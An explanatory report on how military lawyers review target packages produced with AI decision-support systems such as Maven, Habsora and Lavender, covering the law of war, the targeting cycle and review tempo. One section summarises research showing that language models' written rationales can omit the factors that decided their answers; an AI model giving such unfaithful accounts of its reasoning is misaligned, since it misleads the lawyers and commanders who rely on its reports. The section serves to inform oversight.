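# Military legal advisers' review of machine-generated target lists

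## What does a military legal adviser do when a target is approved?

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, usually in uniform, who advises a commander on the law of war, the rules that govern the conduct of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict). Americans call such a lawyer a judge advocate, or JAG. Much of the job has nothing to do with combat. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, put the number of military lawyers on active duty in the United States at about 5,000, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the force, and list duties including courts-martial, contracts, and soldiers' wills and landlord disputes.

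Some of these lawyers also work in targeting cells, teams of intelligence, weapons, operations and legal officers that prepare strikes for a commander's decision. They read the file on a person or building proposed as a target and tell the commander whether the attack would be lawful. Some proposals now start with software that finds and ranks possible targets, so the lawyer's review is one of the checks before those targets are attacked.

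### The rules

Most of the rules a legal adviser applies are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

Under Article 52, an attacker may strike an object only if it is a military objective, which means it must pass two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge on an enemy supply route may pass both tests one week and fail the second a week later because the front has moved. Under Articles 50 and 51, civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

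The treaty requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States denied that customary law contains any such presumption, and argued that one might require more certainty than combat allows. Since July 2023, however, the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information they have indicates otherwise.

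The adviser next considers proportionality. Under Article 51, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The drafters gave no figure or formula for deciding what is excessive. The test depends on what the attacker expected before the strike, not on what happened, so a strike may be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, and may be unlawful even if by luck it kills none.

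Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If two targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians less. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

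The treaty mentions legal advisers only in Article 82, which requires states to ensure that advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The treaty defines neither phrase. The article does not require a lawyer to review each target, so that practice depends on each military's own doctrine and orders.

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025, but the United States had signed without ratifying and Israel had not signed. Both states must still follow customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Baker and colleagues count military necessity, distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality among the customary principles, and the ICRC also regards the duty to provide legal advisers as customary.

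### How lawyers entered the targeting room

Lawyers are newcomers to this work. The fullest account of how they became involved is *The War Lawyers*, a book by Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, who summarised his findings in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021). Jones spent much of a decade studying the American and Israeli militaries and interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel with experience of targeting. These interviews are good evidence of how participants understood their work, but they cannot show how often a lawyer stopped a strike. Jones also finished his research before AI-generated target lists became a public issue.

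In the Second World War, American military lawyers counted as part of the supply services. One of them, Colonel Howard Brundage, recalled being "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger". In Vietnam, officers literally locked lawyers out of the control rooms where they chose air targets. The My Lai massacre began to change this. American soldiers killed more than 300 civilians there in 1968, and an Army investigation found that poor training in the law of war was one of many causes. The Department of Defense then set up its Law of War Program, which brought lawyers into teaching the law and drafting rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its troops may use force.

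Restraint was only part of the motive for moving military lawyers closer to operations. From the start, these lawyers also offered the law as a help in fighting. Many Vietnam veterans believed that the law had restricted them too much and helped to lose the war. Military lawyers replied that many of the restrictions had been political, and they often had to tell commanders that actions they had assumed were illegal were allowed.

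Article 82 followed in 1977, but lawyers did not systematically advise on air targets until the Gulf War of 1990–91, when they vetted planned targets in Iraq from a headquarters in Tampa and bunkers in Riyadh. After 2001 this work was mainly based at the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where lawyers from the United States and other NATO countries covered targets around the clock. The Americans eventually moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters to within a few minutes of the operations floor. One lawyer told Jones of advising on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

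### One target, from nomination to assessment

Suppose intelligence analysts suspect that a metal workshop in a residential street is making rocket parts. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for operations involving more than one American service, sets out a six-phase cycle through which the workshop could become a target. It describes the lawyer's duty broadly, as advising the commander and staff on the law of war, the rules of engagement and other legal issues in target recommendations and decisions. The specific questions below are the ones the treaty rules raise at each point.

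In the first phase, before anyone has looked at the workshop, the commander sets objectives and priorities and decides who may validate targets and which actions against them are authorised. The lawyer advises on these orders, explaining what the rules of engagement mean and checking whether the guidance complies with them and with the law.

In the second phase, someone nominates the workshop, which means proposing it as a target for approval. Staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational planning and legal information. The finished file, often called a target package, covers the target's identity and location, the evidence, the expected civilian harm and the proposed weapon. Staff also have to know whether the workshop is on the no-strike list, a database of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and neutral embassies. If the commander sees a high risk of mistaken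 identity, or thinks the workshop may also serve civilians, the intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies. Many targets therefore reach the lawyer unvetted.

Validation, the core of the legal review, comes next and usually takes place before a board. The board has to establish that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In another of its reservations to the 2021 NATO doctrine, the United States said its own practice requires review by intelligence officers, operations officers and a legal adviser. For the workshop, the lawyer needs to know what evidence there is of rocket production, how old it is, and whether production continues. If the parts moved elsewhere last month, the building may no longer meet either test in Article 52. If the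 workshop passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

In the third phase, weapons specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate the collateral damage, using a standard method that shows the commander the likely harm to civilians and their property. The lawyer can then use this estimate to consider precautions and proportionality. Precautions include whether a smaller bomb would do, and whether a strike at night would put fewer people at risk because the workers are gone, or more because the neighbours are at home and asleep. Proportionality concerns whether the remaining harm is excessive for the sake of one workshop, which the estimate does not determine. The Joint Chiefs state that neither a mechanical process nor the casualty figure alone may settle whether to strike, and they send cases above a set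 threshold of sensitivity to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

In the fourth phase, planners present a draft list of prioritised targets, on which the workshop may be one of many, and brief the commander on their reasoning. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list.

The fifth phase is planning and flying the mission. The crew and the operations staff confirm that the target is at the location given in the file and that the situation has not changed. If a bus full of children stops outside, the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend the strike applies whether or not a lawyer is available. If one is, the commander may ask the lawyer again whether the strike is proportionate.

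Assessment is the last phase. Staff compare the damage with the plan, check how the weapon performed, record civilian harm and recommend a second strike if the first one failed. Legal advisers take part in this work and in any investigation, according to Jones. A second strike on the workshop would be a new attack, so the lawyer would have to ask the same questions again, using new information about who has entered the ruins.

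US Army artillery units use a shorter cycle: decide, detect, deliver, assess. The Field Artillery Association's article *King of Battle, Your counsel is calling* ties legal principles to these steps in much the same way. It places choosing only valid military targets under "decide" and checking the surrounding area for civilians under "detect".

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The workshop will probably stay where it is for months, so planners can use deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, typically within the current 24-hour period, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a garage or fighters who open fire on a patrol. The staff then go through six quick steps, which the Joint Chiefs call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Legal validation happens in the fourth step, while the same people are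 also choosing a weapon, clearing the area of friendly forces and estimating collateral damage. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, the approval process may be even shorter.

The same legal rules apply to planned and dynamic targets. Officially, the intelligence standards are also the same, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail, and treat it as ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Jones's interviewees were confident in the intelligence on planned targets but often admitted to serious gaps in the intelligence on dynamic ones. At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, each officer whose agreement the commander needed, including lawyers, held a table tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised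 the strike when every paddle showed green. An official who had worked there told Jones that "sometimes it took seconds."

By Jones's figures, about 85 per cent of targets in the American-led campaign against Islamic State since 2014 had been dynamic rather than planned, although he warns that the strike data are hard to separate by type. He also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation that found that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. That finding does not isolate the effect of hurried legal review, because dynamic strikes often happen in the middle of a fight, with worse information and troops at risk, and any of these could raise the toll.

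### What "approval" means

The legal adviser gives an opinion on the target and the commander gives the order, so the common statement that a lawyer approved a strike is imprecise. American officers have a slogan for this, "JAGs advise; commanders decide", to which Baker and colleagues add the condition that the commander decides among lawful options. The commander is responsible for the decision whatever the advice was. The ICRC likewise states in its 2003 factsheet *Legal advisers in armed forces* that the adviser does not replace the commander, who remains responsible.

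The word "approval" is also misleading because a favourable legal opinion means only that the law does not prohibit the strike. American lawyers separate what the law requires from what they would advise as a matter of prudence. An adviser can tell a commander that a strike on the workshop would be lawful and still recommend against it, perhaps because it would turn the town against the force.

In practice the lawyer's opinion can matter much more than the slogan suggests. The commander in Baghdad required the lawyer's green paddle before firing, which came close to giving the lawyer a veto, though the commander kept the authority. Jones found that commanders elsewhere asked their lawyers "can we go ahead?", as if they needed the lawyer's permission, and some also wanted moral reassurance.

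How much weight the advice carries depends on the military and the commander. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that in the 1990s a lawyer at an operational planning meeting was unheard of, and that the Israeli military now "cannot move without them". American commanders have wide latitude in how they use lawyers. Some keep one beside them day and night, while others prefer to reach one by pager. The chain of command may also matter. The ICRC describes one arrangement in which the adviser answers only to the commander and another in which the adviser also answers to the defence ministry's legal department. The second ought to make an unwelcome opinion easier to give, because the lawyer has a superior besides the commander.

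### Where AI comes in

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets, or ways to attack them, and leaves the decision to people. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a wider definition that covers software for almost any military task involving large amounts of mixed data. Systems in use for targeting include the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli systems Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender.

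For the workshop, such a system would most likely act in the second phase, before any lawyer had opened the folder. It might identify the building from satellite images and intercepted calls, compare it with known weapons sites and propose it as a target. Other tools can act later, for instance by suggesting a weapon.

Writers disagree about how far software shapes the targeting decisions that legal advisers review. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE that defends the Israeli military's practice says the military uses its AI systems only in the intelligence-gathering phase. It says later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers, who check the factual assertions as well as the law. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) disputes that such software is merely an aid. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023,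 it argues that the software is increasingly involved in the core targeting functions of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. The JUSTICE article relies on the military's standing procedures and Dorsey and Bo on reported use, so they are not describing quite the same thing. On either account, the lawyer who validates a target starts from a file that the software helped to compile.

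## What does an AI-assisted target package tell the lawyer, and what does it leave out?

What an AI-assisted target package contains depends on the software and the staff who use it, and armed forces publish little about either. Most of what is publicly known about the three best-known systems comes from company brochures, journalists' interviews and, for Israel, an official explanation that anonymous officers contradict.

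### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main American software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for objects with software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the most detailed public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

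The system shows drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other data together on one map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, reported that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Analysts used to work from several unconnected systems, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in 2026 that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

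Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and put a yellow box round anything that looks like a target. Human analysts are responsible for checking these boxes, but the check can be very quick. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

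Once a user selects a detected object, the system can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. CSIS gives time to strike, distance and fuel as examples of the criteria. Its examples don't include likely civilian harm, which a lawyer thinking about precautions would want to compare across the options.

The newest part is a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Staff can use it to question the system in ordinary English, analyse uploaded documents and build their own tools. The model was Anthropic's Claude during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use, so another company's model may replace it.

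Reporters disagree about what the language model contributes. Manson told the podcast host Jon Bateman that language models speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find the targets (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) likewise describes Claude as an interface that helps other modules work together and does not recommend targets. But Katie Livingstone of Military Times wrote, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance.

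None of these sources describes the file that reaches a lawyer at Central Command. The nearest public equivalent is the target record in Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023). Each target is a card that moves across columns from identification to damage assessment. Staff attach photographs, documents and detections to the card, set the target's location and specify the approvals it needs, and the software logs their changes. It can also warn that intelligence is ageing and show nearby entries from the no-strike list. Such a record would give a lawyer a lot of useful information if staff filled it in.

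A package can also contain very little information. In 2022 American officers passed what they called "points of interest" to Ukraine, and Kraus reports that these often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Ukrainian forces could add their own intelligence. A lawyer who received only those three items would have almost nothing to review.

### Habsora and Lavender

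*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024, last updated 19 October 2026) describes two systems, Habsora and Lavender. It says Habsora combines large amounts of data and suggests physical objects, such as buildings, for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst must independently check the basis of the suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant information, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. Under IDF procedures, neither a Habsora suggestion nor a Lavender entry can be the sole basis for a target.

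*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. It reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, officers received sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and were not required to check why the machine had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One source, whom +972 called B., said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure that the target was male, and that people often served as a "rubber stamp". Common Dreams reported that he also said a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds". According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report said that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically".

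These accounts differ partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did early in the war. Both could be true if the army suspended its procedures. On Lavender, though, the two sides contradict each other directly, because the IDF denies that the database is a list of people to attack and the officers say they used it as one. Outsiders have little means of settling this, since the IDF offers no records of how officers applied the rules and Abraham's sources are anonymous. Human Rights Watch studied both tools but could not document when, where, or with what other intelligence the military used them.

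Human Rights Watch has reconstructed how Lavender probably works. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli officer in charge of data science described a tool for "finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes to be Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learns which characteristics are shared by people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, searches the rest of the population for them, and gives each person a score. A 2021 book by the head of the same intelligence unit suggests what might raise a score: social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, or frequent changes of phone or address. Many civilians in a war zone would also change phone or address often. According to media reports, officers set the score above which a person counts as a target. Less is known about Habsora, though Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns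 in the same way.

The accounts imply different files for the lawyer to review. Under the IDF's procedure, the file should contain an analyst's own case for the target, which the lawyer can question. After a 20-second check, it would contain a name and the fact that the person is male.

### Does Maven write the legal justification?

In March 2026 several outlets reported that the AI in Maven also does legal work. Livingstone gave the most specific account, writing that Claude was "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike". If so, lawyers would be reviewing a legal case drafted by the same software that helped to select the target.

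The claim seems to go back to one sentence in a Guardian story of 3 March by Robert Booth and Dan Milmo, who wrote, without giving a source, that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". RUSI's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026) lists the story under its original headline, and Madan's *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran* reproduces it. The technology site The Decoder repeated the claim and credited the Guardian. On 12 March the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) said that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal. Livingstone's article, later that month, described Claude drafting the justifications rather than Palantir's system evaluating the legal grounds. She may have had her own source, but she names none.

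None of these reports cites an official, soldier or company document for the claim, so it rests on the press alone. CSIS, which had access to Palantir's documents, mentions only a different legal task, concerning the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies, and says the system includes a policy library powered by a language model. The Guardian's claim could still be true, because Palantir's list of capabilities is not exhaustive and one of its tools lets users build language-model functions without writing code. A unit could therefore build its own legal drafting aid. A journalist who covers the system also told NPR that, in getting approval for a target, "everything short of sign-off Claude can help with", according to the copy in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. That could include legal paperwork, though the journalist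 did not mention any.

### Conclusion, score, evidence and reason

If software had nominated the metal workshop suspected of making rocket parts, the lawyer might want the file to include the system's conclusion, its confidence score, the evidence and its sources, and the reason the system weighted that evidence as it did.

Any package will contain a conclusion, but it may not be the one the lawyer needs. A computer-vision label identifies what an object looks like, such as a lorry or a launcher. The IDF says Habsora points to objects with a greater potential of "military affiliation". The lawyer has to know whether a building meets the two tests in Article 52 today, and one that belongs to an armed group could fail both.

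Some systems can also supply a score. A score of the kind Human Rights Watch describes measures how closely a person resembles the examples used to train the tool. Only testing can establish whether a score of 0.9 means a nine in ten chance of being right. According to Livingstone, an experimental US Air Force tool in 2021 gave its confidence as 90 per cent when its accuracy was about 25 per cent. The lawyer also needs to know the threshold, which officers choose. If they lower it, more people become targets although the evidence against each of them is the same. If the file gives only the label, the lawyer cannot tell whether the person scored far above the threshold or just over it, which matters because the law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

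Software could supply the evidence better than any other part of the target package. A record like the one in Target Workbench can hold the images, the documents and their dates for a lawyer to open. Staff still have to attach them, and the lawyer needs permission to see them, because Palantir's software shows users only the stages of the process that their security markings allow.

A search that finds no civilian sites near a target can also have missed some. Palantir's collateral concern check searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance of a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that commanders choose the distance and the data to search. The no-strike list is always included but can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding newer material, such as phone locations, social media and reports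 from aid groups. If the check finds nothing near the workshop, the lawyer knows only that the chosen data showed no such places within the chosen distance. American planners reportedly struck an Iranian school in Minab in 2026 using intelligence that still showed a military site.

None of the public descriptions from Palantir, CSIS or the IDF include the last item, the system's reason for weighing the evidence as it did. An Israeli analyst is supposed to see which sources a Habsora suggestion is based on, but a list of sources does not show which of them counted most. Human Rights Watch argues that machine-learning systems by design do not show how they reached an output. Engineers can sometimes estimate how much each input counted by changing the inputs one at a time and watching the score, but that takes time and access to the system.

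A lawyer with a complete file could do without this last item. The legal test is whether the information available to the commander supports treating the workshop as a military objective, and good evidence does so however the software found it. But a system that combines 179 sources also influences which few items people look at and attach. If it gave heavy weight to signs of military use and little to signs of ordinary metalwork, the lawyer would see a convincing file and have no way to notice the selection.

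### Why a written rationale is not the reason

A language model can easily produce something that looks like the missing reason. If asked why the workshop is a target, it might write a clear paragraph that cites two reports and applies Article 52 correctly. But there are two grounds for doubting that the paragraph explains why the workshop was nominated.

The language model that writes the explanation in a target package may not have done the analysis it describes. If a computer-vision model detected lorries outside a workshop and a separate program moved the workshop up the target list, the language model receives only their outputs. It cannot inspect how they weighed the images, so anything it writes about their reasons is a reconstruction.

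The other doubt, which remains even if a single language model made the recommendation, is whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Many models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews several ways of testing that. Turpin and colleagues found that biases in a prompt, such as a hint at a wrong answer or a change in the order of multiple-choice options, could change a model's answer with no corresponding change in its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or asked for an answer without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. They found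 that faithfulness varied between models and tasks.

Newer models that reason at length before answering produce more faithful reasoning, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that it was still not entirely faithful. Researchers detect unfaithful reasoning through contradictions, for example when a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

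For a lawyer, the most serious fault is omission, because every sentence of a rationale may be accurate while the deciding factor is missing. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that models can appear to report their reasoning faithfully while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines gaps between what open-weight models disclose in their thinking and in their final answers. A lawyer would normally see only the final answer. These studies did not test targeting software, so they give no error rate for Maven, but they do show that fluent reasons are weak evidence of how a model reached its output.

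*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factors in the prompt that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the paragraph on the workshop stresses deliveries of steel tube, technical staff could remove the deliveries from the prompt and run the system again. If the workshop stays at the top of the list, the deliveries were not decisive. Staff might have time for this with a deliberate target, but hardly with a dynamic one.

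A rationale that fails the test can still be useful. The lawyer can treat it as an argument by an unknown author, read the reports it cites and judge whether they support the conclusion. Human analysts also write tidy reasons for conclusions that began as hunches, but the lawyer can ask them what other material they had and why they left it out, and they are accountable for their answers. Asking the model would only produce more text of the same kind.

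### Three indications, one phone

Even a package with accurate evidence and clear origins can mislead if the same record appears in it more than once. Suppose that the workshop's file lists three indications:

- A signals report places the phone of a known rocket engineer near the workshop on nine nights in one month.
- A program that maps contacts between people rates the workshop's owner as a probable member of the engineer's network.
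- A summary by a language model describes regular night-time activity at the site, consistent with covert production.

The findings from the intercept, the network analysis and the study of the site are not independent, though they appear to be. The mapping program rated the owner highly because his phone and the engineer's were often in the same place at night, and the language model inferred the night-time activity from the same nine nights of phone data. The engineer had sold his phone in the spring to a welder who works late at the workshop.

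Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is an unreliable stand-in for a person, especially in a war, when people may change numbers and devices. It adds that locations estimated from phone masts are too imprecise to use for attacks.

Invented numbers show how much the repetition matters. Suppose one workshop in ten of this kind makes rocket parts, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the file. Suppose also that each indication is four times as likely to appear if the workshop makes rocket parts as if it does not. Three independent indications would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, giving odds of 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 per cent. If all three repeat one record, the odds increase only fourfold, to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. The law of war sets no percentage, but at 31 per cent the workshop probably does not make rocket parts. Once the sale of the phone is known, even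 that figure is too high.

Software that combines sources makes this error easier to commit, because each processing step can make the same record look like a new finding. The IDF says that Habsora and Lavender generate no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach, so a suggestion from Habsora is not an additional source. A file that lists the suggestion beside the reports behind it counts those reports twice. The rule that a suggestion cannot be the sole basis for a target does not fully prevent this, because an analyst might check the suggestion only against the reports that produced it and end up with several documents that all rest on one source.

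A lawyer could expose the problem in the workshop file with questions such as these:

- What is the original record behind each indication, who collected it, and when? All three answers would name the same phone.
- Did any program use another indication on the list as an input?
- If that record were wrong, what would be left? Here, nothing would.
- Who linked the phone to the engineer, on what evidence, and when did anyone last confirm it?
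- Did the location come from the phone's GPS or from masts, and how many other buildings are within the margin of error?
- Has anyone looked for evidence that does not depend on the phone, such as images of deliveries, and what did they find?
- Which findings pointed to ordinary metalwork, and are they in the file?

The lawyer can ask these questions without technical training, but only someone who can trace each item back to its origin can answer them. A log of changes to the target, like the one in Target Workbench, would help only if staff also recorded where each item came from.

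## Can legal review keep pace with machine-speed target lists?

Tracing each item in a target package back to its origin takes time. Software lets people produce the packages faster, so a lawyer may now receive far more of them in a day with no more time to read them.

### The tempo

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, that was ten times what they could have managed before they had the system. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 targets, DefenseScoop reported. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, put it at more than 13,000 by 9 April. These totals imply that the pace fell to about 400 targets a day for the rest of the first 12 days, and to about 260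 a day over the next four weeks.

US Army leaders hope to go much faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. About 20 people in the corps's targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. The next goal was for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Vision of Humanity says Cooper "seemingly confirmed" that his forces had reached this goal, but he said only that work that used to take hours or days now takes seconds, and gave no hourly rate.

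Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 a day.

Some of the gain comes from moving information faster. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, passing a target's details to the Marines who fired at it took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to a general quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That saves more than 12 hours without anyone having to think faster, but a lawyer still has to read the evidence at human speed.

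### Minutes per target

The number of lawyers who review Central Command's targets is not public, so this calculation assumes that ten are on duty at every hour of the day and do nothing but review targets. Each lawyer would have about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and 36 seconds at 1,000 an hour.

| Tempo | One target every | Time per target with ten lawyers on duty | Lawyers on duty if each target gets 30 minutes |
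|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day (Kochavi's figure) | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 2 |
| 320 a day (average in Iran to 9 April) | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 a day (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 21 |
| 1,000 an hour (Army goal) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 500 |

The 30-minute standard in the last column is invented, but the questions about the engineer's phone in the workshop file could easily take that long if an analyst had to look up the answers.

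A lawyer who spends half an hour on each target can review 16 in an eight-hour shift. Even with no days off, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take about 63 lawyers, which the United States could find. Reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 500 lawyers at a time, or 1,500 across three shifts. The whole US Air Force has about 1,300 lawyers on active duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*.

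The hourly goal is easier to meet than it looks, because lawyers need not review the targets that other staff dismiss. If staff dismissed nine in ten, ten lawyers would have six minutes for each of the rest. But the averages assume that targets arrive evenly. If ten lawyers used their full 14 minutes on every target, a burst of nominations or a few hard cases would create a queue that they could not clear until the pace dropped.

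The Jerusalem Post reported that as many as three dozen full-time lawyers from the Israeli military's International Law Department, along with about 100 reservists, advised commanders during the war that began in October 2023. Some worked with the high command and others at regional and divisional headquarters. If the 36 full-time lawyers each spent eight hours a day only on targets, they could give nearly three hours to each of Kochavi's 100 daily targets.

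The department's lawyers also advised on tunnels, mass detention, humanitarian aid, soldiers at risk of arrest abroad, the evacuation of more than a million people at a time, and rules of engagement for up to 50,000 ground troops. If targets took up a quarter of the lawyers' time, the three hours would shrink to about 43 minutes. The newspaper's account seems to come largely from the department's own officials, and it gives no figures for how many targets the lawyers reviewed or how long they spent on each.

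### Lists reviewed before the war

The best objection to this arithmetic is that lawyers review an opening-day list in advance, since military staffs build such lists over months or years. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes a Central Command intelligence staff that maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, which lawyers review before planners turn them into orders for aircraft two days ahead.

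The objection largely refutes the 14-minute figure as an account of the first day in Iran. If ten lawyers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent two hours on each, they would finish in 25 working days, and Central Command had much longer than that to prepare.

An early review can be out of date by the time of the strike. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists re-checking approved targets "at reasonable intervals", and whenever new information warrants it, among the precautions an attacker may need to take. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, quotes the passage in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). At ten minutes a target, ten lawyers could re-check 1,000 targets in about two working days. But they would notice a change only if someone had recorded it, and at Minab the intelligence on the school was reportedly out of date.

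Early review also does nothing for targets that forces find during the fighting, and several accounts suggest that there were many. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets and was "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command before Cooper, said his staff had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". If Kurilla meant "dynamically" in the doctrinal sense, no lawyer could have reviewed these targets months earlier, but he may have been using the word loosely.

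There is no public figure for how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran came from pre-war lists. The share of new targets probably rose as those lists ran down, while the daily total fell. Even if every target in the last four weeks had been new, ten lawyers would have had about 55 minutes for each. A fairly small team could therefore have kept up with the average pace of that war after the first two weeks, though it would have been harder to review a strike on a launcher that was about to drive away in time.

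### Review in seconds

Some of the evidence on hurried review predates the current software. In the campaign against Islamic State, where most targets were dynamic, the commander in Baghdad cleared many thousands of strikes after waiting for green paddles, which lawyers held up to show they agreed. A lawyer who showed green within seconds was not necessarily careless, because the criteria were set in advance and the lawyer might already have followed the target for an hour. But the paddle did not show how much the lawyer knew.

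Craig Jones wrote for the Lieber Institute that some other lawyers told him they had been woken at night by a pager or phone and had made split-second judgments on limited information. They learned to state their conclusion first and give their reasons afterwards if there was time.

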